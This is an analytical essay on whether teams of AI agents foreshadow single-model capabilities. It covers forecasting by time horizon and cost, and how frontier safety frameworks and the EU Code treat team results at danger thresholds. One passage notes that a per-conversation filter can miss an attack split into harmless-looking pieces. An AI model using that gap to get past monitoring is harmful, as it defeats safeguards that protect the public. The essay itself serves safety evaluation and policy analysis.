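The extrapolation to a billion agents is the weakest premise. Trammell argues that the number of agents that can work usefully on a problem depends on "parallelization technology", the methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. He counts Anthropic's agent teams as an example. If he is right, a curve that flattens at 100 agents partly reflects the limits of today's methods, and a better method could move the point where it flattens. Mirhoseini's task queue may be a small example of this. The blogger Noah Smith, in his introduction to Naam's essay, notes that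 many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is at least one breakthrough on a very hard problem, though a tenth as many agents might also have succeeded.

Giansiracusa holds that a colony of models, rather than any single model, defines the frontier of AI. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) take a similar position in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. They think artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, and point out that major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were highly social.

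For the most capable AI systems to be groups of agents, some groups must do things that no single model can, and this must stay true as single models improve. The Fermat proofs and the ArXivMath results support the first condition. But large teams don't always produce finished work. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that a swarm run by the coding company Cursor built a web browser from scratch, but that the browser fell far short of polished software.

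The comparison with human society is weaker support. People gain from working together partly because they know different things and can't merge their memories, whereas copies of a model start out knowing the same things. Groups can also make their members do worse, as the title of the blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) suggests. The post is a friendly reply to an essay in *Science* that argued from humanity's collective intelligence to that of AI agents.

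The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose one agent solves 35% of a set of problems, four agents solve 57%, and 400 agents solve 60%. Naam would be right that hundreds of agents add very little beyond the first few, but the best result would still come from a group, as Giansiracusa says.

### Better single models, and teams of them

People who expect absorption can reply that a single model doesn't need a team's advantages if it gets the same result another way. Contexts are getting longer. Anthropic's research system had to work around a limit of 200,000 tokens in 2025, and a year later GPT-5.6 Sol could hold a million. Many jobs that needed several contexts then would fit in one now. The largest jobs still wouldn't fit. The 1,000 agents in the second Fermat run wrote 2 billion tokens, which would fill 2,000 million-token contexts. But a better model might find a shorter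 route and not need to write most of those tokens.

Faster generation is a stronger reply, because it also shortens the work that a team can't divide. If 90% of a job is divisible, a model that writes ten times as fast would finish just ahead of 1,000 agents at the old speed. If 99% is divisible, it would have to write 91 times as fast to match them. But faster writing doesn't shorten a software build or a laboratory test. Trammell notes that each step of an AI training run has to wait for the one before, so only something like faster chips will shorten the run.

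A better model also needs fewer attempts. If it solves a problem on its first try, the 15 other agents that used to attempt the same problem are no longer needed.

A developer can copy the better model too, which is a problem for all three replies. A thousand copies of the faster model are again 9.9 times as fast as one copy on a job that is 90% divisible. Likewise, ten agents with the longer context can together hold ten times as much as one.

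For repeated attempts, a simple model shows how the lead returns on harder tasks. Let *a* be a model's ability and *d* a task's difficulty, and suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*)).

A single attempt then succeeds half the time when *d* = *a*. Sixteen independent attempts with a perfect checker succeed half the time when each has a 4.2% chance, which happens at about *d* = *a* + 3.1. If the next model's ability is *a* + 3.1, it matches the old team by itself, but sixteen copies of it succeed half the time at about *d* = *a* + 6.2.

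The team's lead reappears only if there are harder tasks of the same kind and someone can check the answers to them. With a poor checker, most of the lead disappears. The single attempt also uses only a sixteenth of the team's budget, so an agent that could spend the whole budget on one long attempt might do just as well.

The results so far are consistent with teams regaining their lead after a single model catches up, but they aren't conclusive. On web searches, Kimi K2.6 working alone beat the previous model's swarm, but its own swarm scored about 3 points higher than it did alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is much stronger than the models in most studies of teams, also gained a great deal from teamwork when Lattimer and colleagues gave it problems it usually failed.

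Better models may also organise their copies better. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong to expect that people would have to design teams of agents carefully, as they would a company, because AI turned out to be able to learn to organise work too. Training can therefore put a manager's skill into one model's weights, but the model still needs other agents to manage.

The table sorts the advantages by how far a single model is likely to take them over. Two of them mostly don't depend on running many agents at once.

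| Team advantage | Absorbed by one model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts | Likely | Training makes successful attempts more common, if the model ever succeeds |
| Roles and planning | Likely | One model can follow the same steps in one conversation |
| Different tools | Likely | A developer can give one agent all the tools, though a long list makes choosing harder |
| Text held in separate contexts | Partly | Longer contexts and good notes replace much of it, but the largest jobs still exceed one context |
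| Checking by a fresh copy | Partly | A model can learn to catch many of its slips, but it still has the reasoning behind them in its context |
| Models trained on different data | Partly | Distillation transfers knowledge, but one model can't supply a second, independent opinion |
| Private information | Unlikely | The owners decide who may read it, and training doesn't change their decision |
| Shorter elapsed time | Unlikely | One agent works in sequence, and any gain in its speed also speeds up a team of its copies |

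## Using team results to forecast single models

Even when training can move a team's advantage into one model, a forecaster has to estimate when that will happen. Some safety frameworks require developers to make such forecasts. One approach is to express the team's lead in months of ordinary progress. But the estimate for the same team can be quite different depending on whether the forecaster measures progress by the length of task that models can do or by the price of a given score.

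### A lead measured in task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability by time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an agent attempts a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR estimates how long each would take a skilled person, mostly by timing people on it. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. If single models' horizons double every *D* months, a team's lead in months is

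lead = *D* × log₂(*H*_team / *H*_single).

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours. A team with a horizon of 108 hours, four times as long, would be two doublings ahead, or about 7 months.

A fourfold lead in time horizon is smaller than it may sound. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025), reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If a team had four times GPT-5's horizon and its success fell as quickly with task length, it would succeed about 76% of the time on tasks where GPT-5 succeeds half the time.

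The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) gives 196 days for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate the same fourfold lead equals 13 months. The faster rate is probably the better guide for now, though it could change again. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of progress, including METR's horizon. In the best fit, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones.

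Errors in the horizons matter less if the team and the single model attempt the same tasks. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible changes to the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift both horizons in the same direction and mostly cancel out of their ratio. It would not cancel if the team's horizon came from someone's guess at how long a project would take a person, and an error of a factor of 2.3 would then shift the forecast by more than 4 months.

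Equal ratios between time horizons don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fourfold lead in time horizon within the 2-to-30-minute range would mean very little.

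The bigger difficulty is that METR wouldn't count many team projects as long tasks. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Teams do best on that kind of work. Suppose Carlini's C compiler would have taken one person 1,000 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, the model his 16 agents ran on, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the formula would put the team 6.4 doublings, or 23 months, ahead of the model alone. But agents could build and test much of the compiler in parts, and one finished compiler doesn't establish a 50% success rate on projects of that size.

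### A lead measured in money

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a team costs *r* times as much as a single agent, its lead on price in months is

lead = 12 × log(*r*) / log(13).

A team that costs 15 times as much as a single agent is therefore about 13 months ahead. By the end of that period, achieving the team's score should cost what achieving the single agent's score costs today. This forecast can't determine whether one model or a team of cheaper models will achieve it.

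A factor of 15 is high for today's teams. Anthropic's 2025 research system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, which corresponds to about 6 months. The teams in the Vals AI test cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, which corresponds to 3 to 8 months.

Prices also fall at very different rates on different tests. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop. At that pace, a 15-fold difference would disappear in about 7 months instead of 13.

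A worse problem is that the formula doesn't account for how well the team did. In the Vals AI test, Claude Opus 5.5's team at medium effort cost 2.2 times as much as the single agent and scored slightly lower, yet the formula puts it nearly 4 months ahead. The conversion makes sense only when the extra money buys a higher score, and even then a forecaster should check how well one agent would score with the same budget. For example, the formula puts GPT 6 Sol's medium-effort team about 4 months ahead, but one agent with the same budget would probably have scored about as well, so the forecaster could have made the same forecast without running a team.

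### Why the two answers differ

| Team's advantage | Assumed rate of progress | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 4 times as long | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Tasks 4 times as long | Horizon doubles every 196 days | 13 months |
| 15 times the cost | Price falls 13-fold a year | 13 months |
| 15 times the cost | Price falls 750-fold in 18 months | 7 months |

The choice of rate matters as much as the choice of method. With the two standard rates, the methods give different results because they estimate different things. The horizon formula estimates when a single model will be able to do the team's longest tasks, at any price. The cost formula estimates when the team's score will cost as little as a single agent's score does now. Both estimates could be right for the same team. A single model might be able to do the work after 7 months at several times today's single-agent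 price, and the price might take another 6 months to fall to today's level.

The two methods would agree only if extra spending increased ability at the same rate that time does. In a year, single models' horizons grow about 10-fold and the price of reaching a given score falls 13-fold. At those rates, a team that costs 15 times as much would need a horizon about 11 times as long for both methods to give 13 months. The team in the example has a horizon only 4 times as long, which corresponds to about seven months of progress.

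Another limitation of the horizon formula is that it uses the team's result only to set the target of 108 hours. The date comes from extending the single-model trend to that target, so a forecaster who had never heard of the team would give the same date for a single model that can do 108-hour tasks.

A team's result improves a forecast only when it adds information that the trend in single-model scores doesn't provide. If all single agents score zero on a new benchmark, there is no trend to extend, but a team that solves 10% of the tasks shows that current models can do some of them. It also shows which ones, and a single model may solve those next. Where a trend exists, the team's result adds information only if single models later improve faster than the trend on the tasks where teams were ahead.

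### Forecasts for low and high elicitation

A forecaster can avoid choosing an exchange rate by drawing separate trends for models with little elicitation and models with a lot. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and the MATS research programme did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models.

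The low-elicitation forecast used scores from 17 models run in the same simple scaffold, which had two command shells, a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. The high-elicitation forecast added the best published scores. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Forecast | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
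|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The lead is the time between the two trends. Elicitation brought forward the date of reaching 90% by 22 months on SWE-bench Verified but by only 6 months on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the lead on Cybench is small because fewer people had tried to raise scores on it. A lead measured this way therefore depends partly on how popular the benchmark is with engineers.

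The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified turned out somewhat too high. In the same forum thread, a user put the best score at 75% around GPT-5's release in August 2025, ten points below what the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted for the end of that month. In November, Anthropic announced a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. That is about 6 points below the forecast of 87% for January, a smaller miss than the method's typical error of 9.5 points when Pimpale and colleagues tested it on older benchmarks. They had warned that the forecast might be too low because it left out models that think for longer before answering, and Apollo Research noted that some of the researchers thought it was too low.

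The low forecast was probably too low, but it is harder to check because it assumes the forecasters' own scaffold. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of 260 configurations, GPT-5 working alone scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, although on only 20 tasks. Anthropic's 80.9% was also for a single agent, with tools and a budget that Anthropic chose. If ordinary single agents had come this close to the best published results, the 33-point gap in the forecast had mostly closed. Extending the two trends separately can't predict this, because the low trend steepens when models learn to do what a scaffold used to do for them, and forecasters see that change only after it happens.

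### An over-correction in March 2026

In one case, projects by groups of agents seem to have moved a forecast of model ability in the wrong direction. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

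Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already seemed much too conservative by March. Opus 4.6 had come out with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra thought this was better than their measured horizons suggested, and no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

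In November, the best public model had a horizon of 27 hours. The January forecast was close, and the March revision seems to have been an overreaction. This test is imperfect, because METR had moved to a new and harder set of tasks by then, and the companies may have had better unreleased models. Cotra also had several reasons for the revision, and the main one was probably the new horizon estimate. Still, 16 agents built the compiler, and the task came with good tests, so it would have been a mistake to treat the result as a measure of one agent's horizon.

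### What a change of scaffold is worth

An older method compares scaffolds with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues (not the group that tested pairs of agents on mazes) introduced the compute-equivalent gain. When a technique raises a model's score without retraining it, the gain is the factor by which the developer would have had to increase pretraining compute to get the same rise. If a model trained with compute *C* scores as well with a scaffold as a model trained with 10*C* scores without one, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 10.

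Some techniques raised scores as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute would. LATS, a scaffold in which an agent explores a tree of possible actions, was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute in large pretraining runs doubles about every nine months, so a 10-fold increase would take about 30 months. In the clearest cases, single models matched earlier scaffolds and teams much sooner, in two to ten months. Growth in pretraining compute is no longer enough to estimate this delay, because developers now also raise scores with better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

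In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues made a similar comparison of prices. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several agent benchmarks, usually with both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the benchmark. In some cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimated that prices usually fall about 10-fold a year, so the strongest cases were worth roughly two years of model progress, or 22 months at Epoch AI's rate of 13-fold a year.

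After allowing for price and benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, the specialised scaffold made models both cheaper and more accurate, but on GAIA it helped some models and hurt others. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a scaffold will do the same for the next model as it did for an earlier one.

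The hundredfold figure also depends on the starting point. The general-purpose scaffold requires a model to take every action by writing Python code, which may be wasteful for some tasks. If so, part of the saving comes from a poor baseline. The specialised scaffolds may also work well only on their own benchmarks, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. Their data can't separate the effect of calling other models from that of better tools or memory, so these results don't show how much of the saving comes from using a team.

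### The single agent's score depends on its budget

Before attributing a team's lead to teamwork, a forecaster needs to know how well one agent does with a larger token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured this for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers gave each agent a very large token budget, summarised its earlier work when its context filled, and let it submit up to 999 answers.

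The last column below converts each increase in the budget into months at Epoch AI's rate, assuming that cost rises in proportion to tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → large budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | Increase in budget, as months of falling prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 20 |
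| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 1 to 2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 30 |

The cost formula would treat a team with 625 times the usual HealthBench budget as 30 months ahead, even though that much extra budget barely raised HealthBench scores. On FrontierMath, extra budget that the formula equates to 11 months of progress raised scores by nearly 12 points, but this figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

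These single-agent scores are generous in that McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the agent hadn't been told which one was right. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. A team that has to choose one answer should be compared with a single agent that also has to choose one.

Newer models generally did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while later ones mostly kept improving. A forecaster who compares single agents at a small fixed budget with teams at a large one could mistake this for a team effect. If each new model gets more out of a large budget, the teams' lead will grow even if working as a team contributes nothing. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range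 of budgets, which would expose the mistake.

They also compared one long run with several shorter ones at the same total cost. Splitting the budget helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the agent only answers questions, and least on tasks where it changes files or programs as it goes. So independent attempts will probably add more to a team's lead on questions than on software projects.

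### Three ways to get the forecast wrong

Forecasters can easily count absorption twice. Single models' time horizons have grown partly because developers trained models to do what scaffolds, and perhaps teams, used to do, so the 3.6-month doubling time already includes absorption. Suppose a forecaster expects the best horizon to rise from 27 hours to 108 in the next 7 months, then multiplies by four again because models will also absorb a team's fourfold lead. The resulting forecast of 432 hours counts absorption twice. Adding something for absorption is justified only if there is reason to expect it to happen faster than it did during the years that produced the trend.

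Another mistake is to treat the best of many scaffolds as typical. Suppose 20 scaffolds all have a true success rate of 60%, and each is tested on its own sample of 100 tasks. Chance will typically move a score by about 5 points, and the highest of the 20 will average about 69%. On a curve like GPT-5's, those 9 points look like a lead of two and a half months, though no scaffold is better than any other. Running the winner again on new tasks removes most of this error. The error is also a reason to distrust a leaderboard's top team result until someone has repeated it.

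A lag measured on one kind of task may not apply to another. Single models took two or three months to match Moonshot AI's swarms at finding facts on the web, where a right answer is easy to recognise. WeirdML, the only Epoch AI measure that showed no speed-up, allows models just five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Developers have trained models less heavily for those conditions. Progress may be slower still on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

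Horizons vary just as much between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for research inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about 5 doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts imply, so closing the gap would take longer than 18 months. These ratios come from Naam's extrapolations, not a direct comparison on the same tasks, but even a much smaller difference would outweigh most teams' lead over single models.

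### A backtest

A backtest makes forecasts using only the data available at some past date, then compares them with what happened. Epoch AI used one to choose between trend lines. It fitted each line to the early results, predicted the next six months, added one more result and repeated. The same method could show whether team scores improve a forecast.

For each benchmark and date, the tester would need the best single-agent score *S*, the team's score *T*, and the best single-agent score six months later. It is better to convert scores to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a rise from 94% to 95% usually takes more than a rise from 50% to 51%. Let *τ* be the later score that the single-model trend predicts. The tester would compare *τ* with a forecast that also uses the team:

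*τ* + *b*(*T* − *S*).

Here *b* is the fraction of the team's lead that single models gained beyond their trend in earlier cases. If *b* is zero, the team's score does not help forecast single models, and if it is one, single models gain the whole lead on top of their normal progress.

Suppose the single agent scores 40%, the team scores 60%, and the trend predicts 55% in six months. If *b* was 0.5 in earlier cases, the forecast that uses the team result is about 65%. If the single model then scores 56%, the trend forecast was off by 1 point and the forecast that used the team result was off by 9. The tester would repeat this for every case and see which method had the smaller average error.

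A third forecast should replace *T* with the score of a single agent that had the team's budget. If this forecast is as accurate as the one using the team's score, the useful information came from the extra compute, and evaluators can get it more simply by giving one agent more tokens. That seems the most likely result for small teams, based on the evidence on debates and web applications. Large teams on long projects could be different, but data on them is the hardest to collect.

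The tester should measure *S* twice, in separate runs, so that one unlucky run doesn't make the team's score look useful, and should list team results as they appear, before anyone knows whether a single model will match them. Because results on one benchmark tend to move together, the tester should sometimes leave out a whole benchmark and predict its results from the others.

The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Suppose trend forecasts are typically off by 9.5 points, as Pimpale and colleagues' were, and team leads vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 10 points. If single models exceed their trend by half of each team's lead, a tester needs about 28 independent benchmarks for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. If they exceed it by a fifth of the lead, the tester needs about 180. The well-known records include only two measurements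 of a single model's lag behind a real team, both on the same benchmark.

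## Team results in safety frameworks and laws

Collecting 28 independent benchmarks for a backtest could take years. A company whose agent team has just passed a danger threshold has to decide much sooner whether to release the model. Under the preview argument's fifth premise, the company should treat the team's result as an early warning. It could instead count the result as a capability the model already has, or disregard it because the threshold applies to models, not teams.

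### Three rules for one score

Suppose a company tests whether its new model can break into well-defended computers, and its policy requires added safeguards at a score of 50% or higher. A single agent running on the model scores 35%, while a team of agents running on the same model scores 55%.

Under a present-capability rule, which doesn't depend on absorption, the company counts the 55% because its customers could build the same team. Before release, it has to add safeguards that work against teams. A filter that checks one conversation at a time might miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces, so the company might need to examine all of a customer's conversations together.

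Under a forecast rule, the company treats 35% as the current score but has to act before a later model reaches 50%. How far before is the safety margin:

margin = monthly gain × (months to build the safeguards + months between tests).

If single agents gain 3 points a month, the safeguards take 4 months to build and the company tests every 2 months, the margin is 18 points. The company then has to start building the added safeguards when a single agent scores 32%, which this model has already passed. It may release this model without them, but it must have them ready for a later model.

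This formula doesn't use the team's 55%. That figure would matter only if single models improved faster than usual on tasks where teams are ahead, which nobody has yet shown. If single models gained 4 points a month on those tasks, for instance, the margin would widen to 24 points and the trigger would fall to 26%.

Under a model-only rule, the company does nothing, because the model's 35% is below the 50% threshold. Supporters of this rule can argue that a developer can't test all the software customers might build around a model, and that whoever runs a dangerous team is responsible for it. But the rule needs a clear line between a model and a team. If the company sold several copies running together under one name, its "model" would score 55% on the same test.

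| Rule | What the company does now | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present capability | Adds safeguards before release | Pays for safeguards it didn't need and refuses some legitimate users | Attackers use a better team than the one it tested |
| Forecast | Builds safeguards and tests again in 2 months | Builds safeguards too early | Attackers use the team before the safeguards apply |
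| Model only | Nothing | None | Attackers use the team until a single agent passes 50% |

An example with invented costs shows when each rule makes sense. Suppose full safeguards cost $100 million and stop any attack, while preparing them costs $20 million. Attacks by a team would do $2 billion of damage if the company had done nothing, and $1 billion if it had prepared and could respond quickly. If *p* is the chance that someone builds the team and attacks with it, the expected costs in millions of dollars are 100 for the present-capability rule, 20 + 1,000*p* for the forecast rule and 2,000*p* for the model-only rule. Doing nothing is cheapest when *p* is below 2%, preparing when it is between 2% and 8%, and adding the full safeguards when it is above 8%. Different costs would move these ranges, and the middle one could disappear if preparing did little to limit the damage.

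The chance of an attack depends heavily on what the team costs to run. Many criminal groups could afford a team like Carlini's 16 agents, which cost just under $20,000 for two weeks' work. Far fewer could afford to run 1,000 agents with a machine each, though a state could.

Two simple checks would prevent many false alarms. The first is to use more tasks. With only 40 tasks, a team with a true success rate of 47% would score 55% or more by luck about one time in five, but with 400 tasks this would almost never happen. The company should also give one agent the team's whole budget. If that agent scores 52%, which is likely when the team is small, all three rules require safeguards now, and the company no longer has to decide whether a team counts.

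### What the current frameworks cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, cover elicitation in their policies. The most relevant company policies here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Companies can also sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act.

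| Text | Version | What the thresholds or tests cover | Allowance for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | "AI systems" | Expected progress can trigger the AI research threshold |
| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Mostly "the model", in one case "a tool-augmented model" | Leading indicators for AI research |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | "Frontier AI models" | Early-warning tests |
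| EU Code, safety and security chapter | 10 July 2025 | Models, tested with scaffolds and tools | A safety margin and estimated timelines |

Anthropic doesn't specify how many agents an "AI system" may contain, but two of its thresholds make sense only if teams count. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons applies when a well-funded group could use the model to do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a group would run as many copies of the model as it found useful. One way to meet the threshold for AI research is for Anthropic's models to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A single agent doing one task at a time could hardly replace a whole research staff.

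Anthropic also tried a numerical safety margin but dropped it. Under its first policy, from 2023, a model was supposed to be far enough below a threshold that a sixfold increase in effective compute wouldn't carry it across. Effective compute combines the amount of training computation with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. Some of its early tests also left out basic elicitation, such as making several attempts and keeping the best.

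In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation with more general requirements. Evaluators had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how further progress would change the scores. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold, but gave no number for that distance. Version 3 asks for a strong argument that the risk is low.

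This history counts against any simple version of the forecast rule. A company with full access to its own models couldn't say how large the margin should be, and sixfold may have been too small. The tree-search scaffold LATS alone was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase in training compute, so an evaluator who tested a model without it could have missed a gain larger than the whole margin, even before any further training.

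OpenAI's framework has two levels for each kind of danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, when given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework also covers distilled models whose abilities rise unexpectedly and agentic systems that substantially extend what OpenAI's models can do, including systems used only internally. Those systems would include a team built by OpenAI. For teams that customers might build, the main protection is that OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, according to a passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

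OpenAI's Critical level for AI research has a leading indicator and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an agent that outperforms the best human research scientists. The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3, made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Only the leading indicator could give a warning before the acceleration began, and a team of agents could meet the lagging indicator without any one agent being superhuman.

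On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access" (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI was applying the present-capability rule to a model and its tools, but this doesn't settle how it would treat a result that needed a hundred copies of Astra.

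*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. A company that bore this overhead for months because of a lucky team score would have a serious objection to the rule. Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so version 2 may not stay in force for long.

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is nearing them, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches them. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the company also committed to giving models suitable scaffolding during tests, so that the results would cover systems people were likely to build with them. This is close to a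 present-capability rule for any agent team that an evaluator can foresee.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework adds tracked capability levels in some areas. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this an improvement, but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. This matters for team results because evaluators have a lot of freedom in deciding which scaffold is suitable and how many agents to run.

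The EU Code combines the present-capability and forecast rules most explicitly. Companies that sign it must test models with up-to-date elicitation, including scaffolds, tools and extra computation at run time. This elicitation must match both what attackers could do and how customers will use the model. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for later improvements and for tests that understate a model's ability, and they must estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. The Code lists access to other AI systems as a possible source of risk. A signatory that knew about the team's 55% result would find it hard to justify reporting only the 35%.

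None of the four texts adopts the model-only rule, but none gives a formula for turning a team's lead into a safety margin either. Converting the lead to months wouldn't provide one, because the result depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress.

### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its filing to sell shares to the public that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on how fast its work was advancing overall and on "what we expect from future models", not on the behaviour of the models it already had.

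This was possible because the threshold can be met without a model that replaces the research staff. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, with a factor of 3 from each of more computing power and better methods. Doubled progress would therefore multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, not 18. Anthropic compares progress with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.

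The evidence from existing models was close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean growth of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times at a factor of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. On 5 November, METR published a broader analysis, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as finding that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. That isn't quite the policy's test, because the pace a year earlier may already have included some help from AI.

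A forecast can therefore trigger a threshold in practice. Anthropic had a good reason to allow this, because benchmark scores show faster progress only months after the research behind it. In its first filing, on 26 October, the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred.

The case supports the fifth premise only in part. Anthropic forecast the speed of its research from its own data, and nothing in the statement relies on a team's result to predict what one model will do. Agent teams can help reach this threshold even if absorption never happens, because a thousand agents could speed up Anthropic's research whether or not a single agent could have done the same work.

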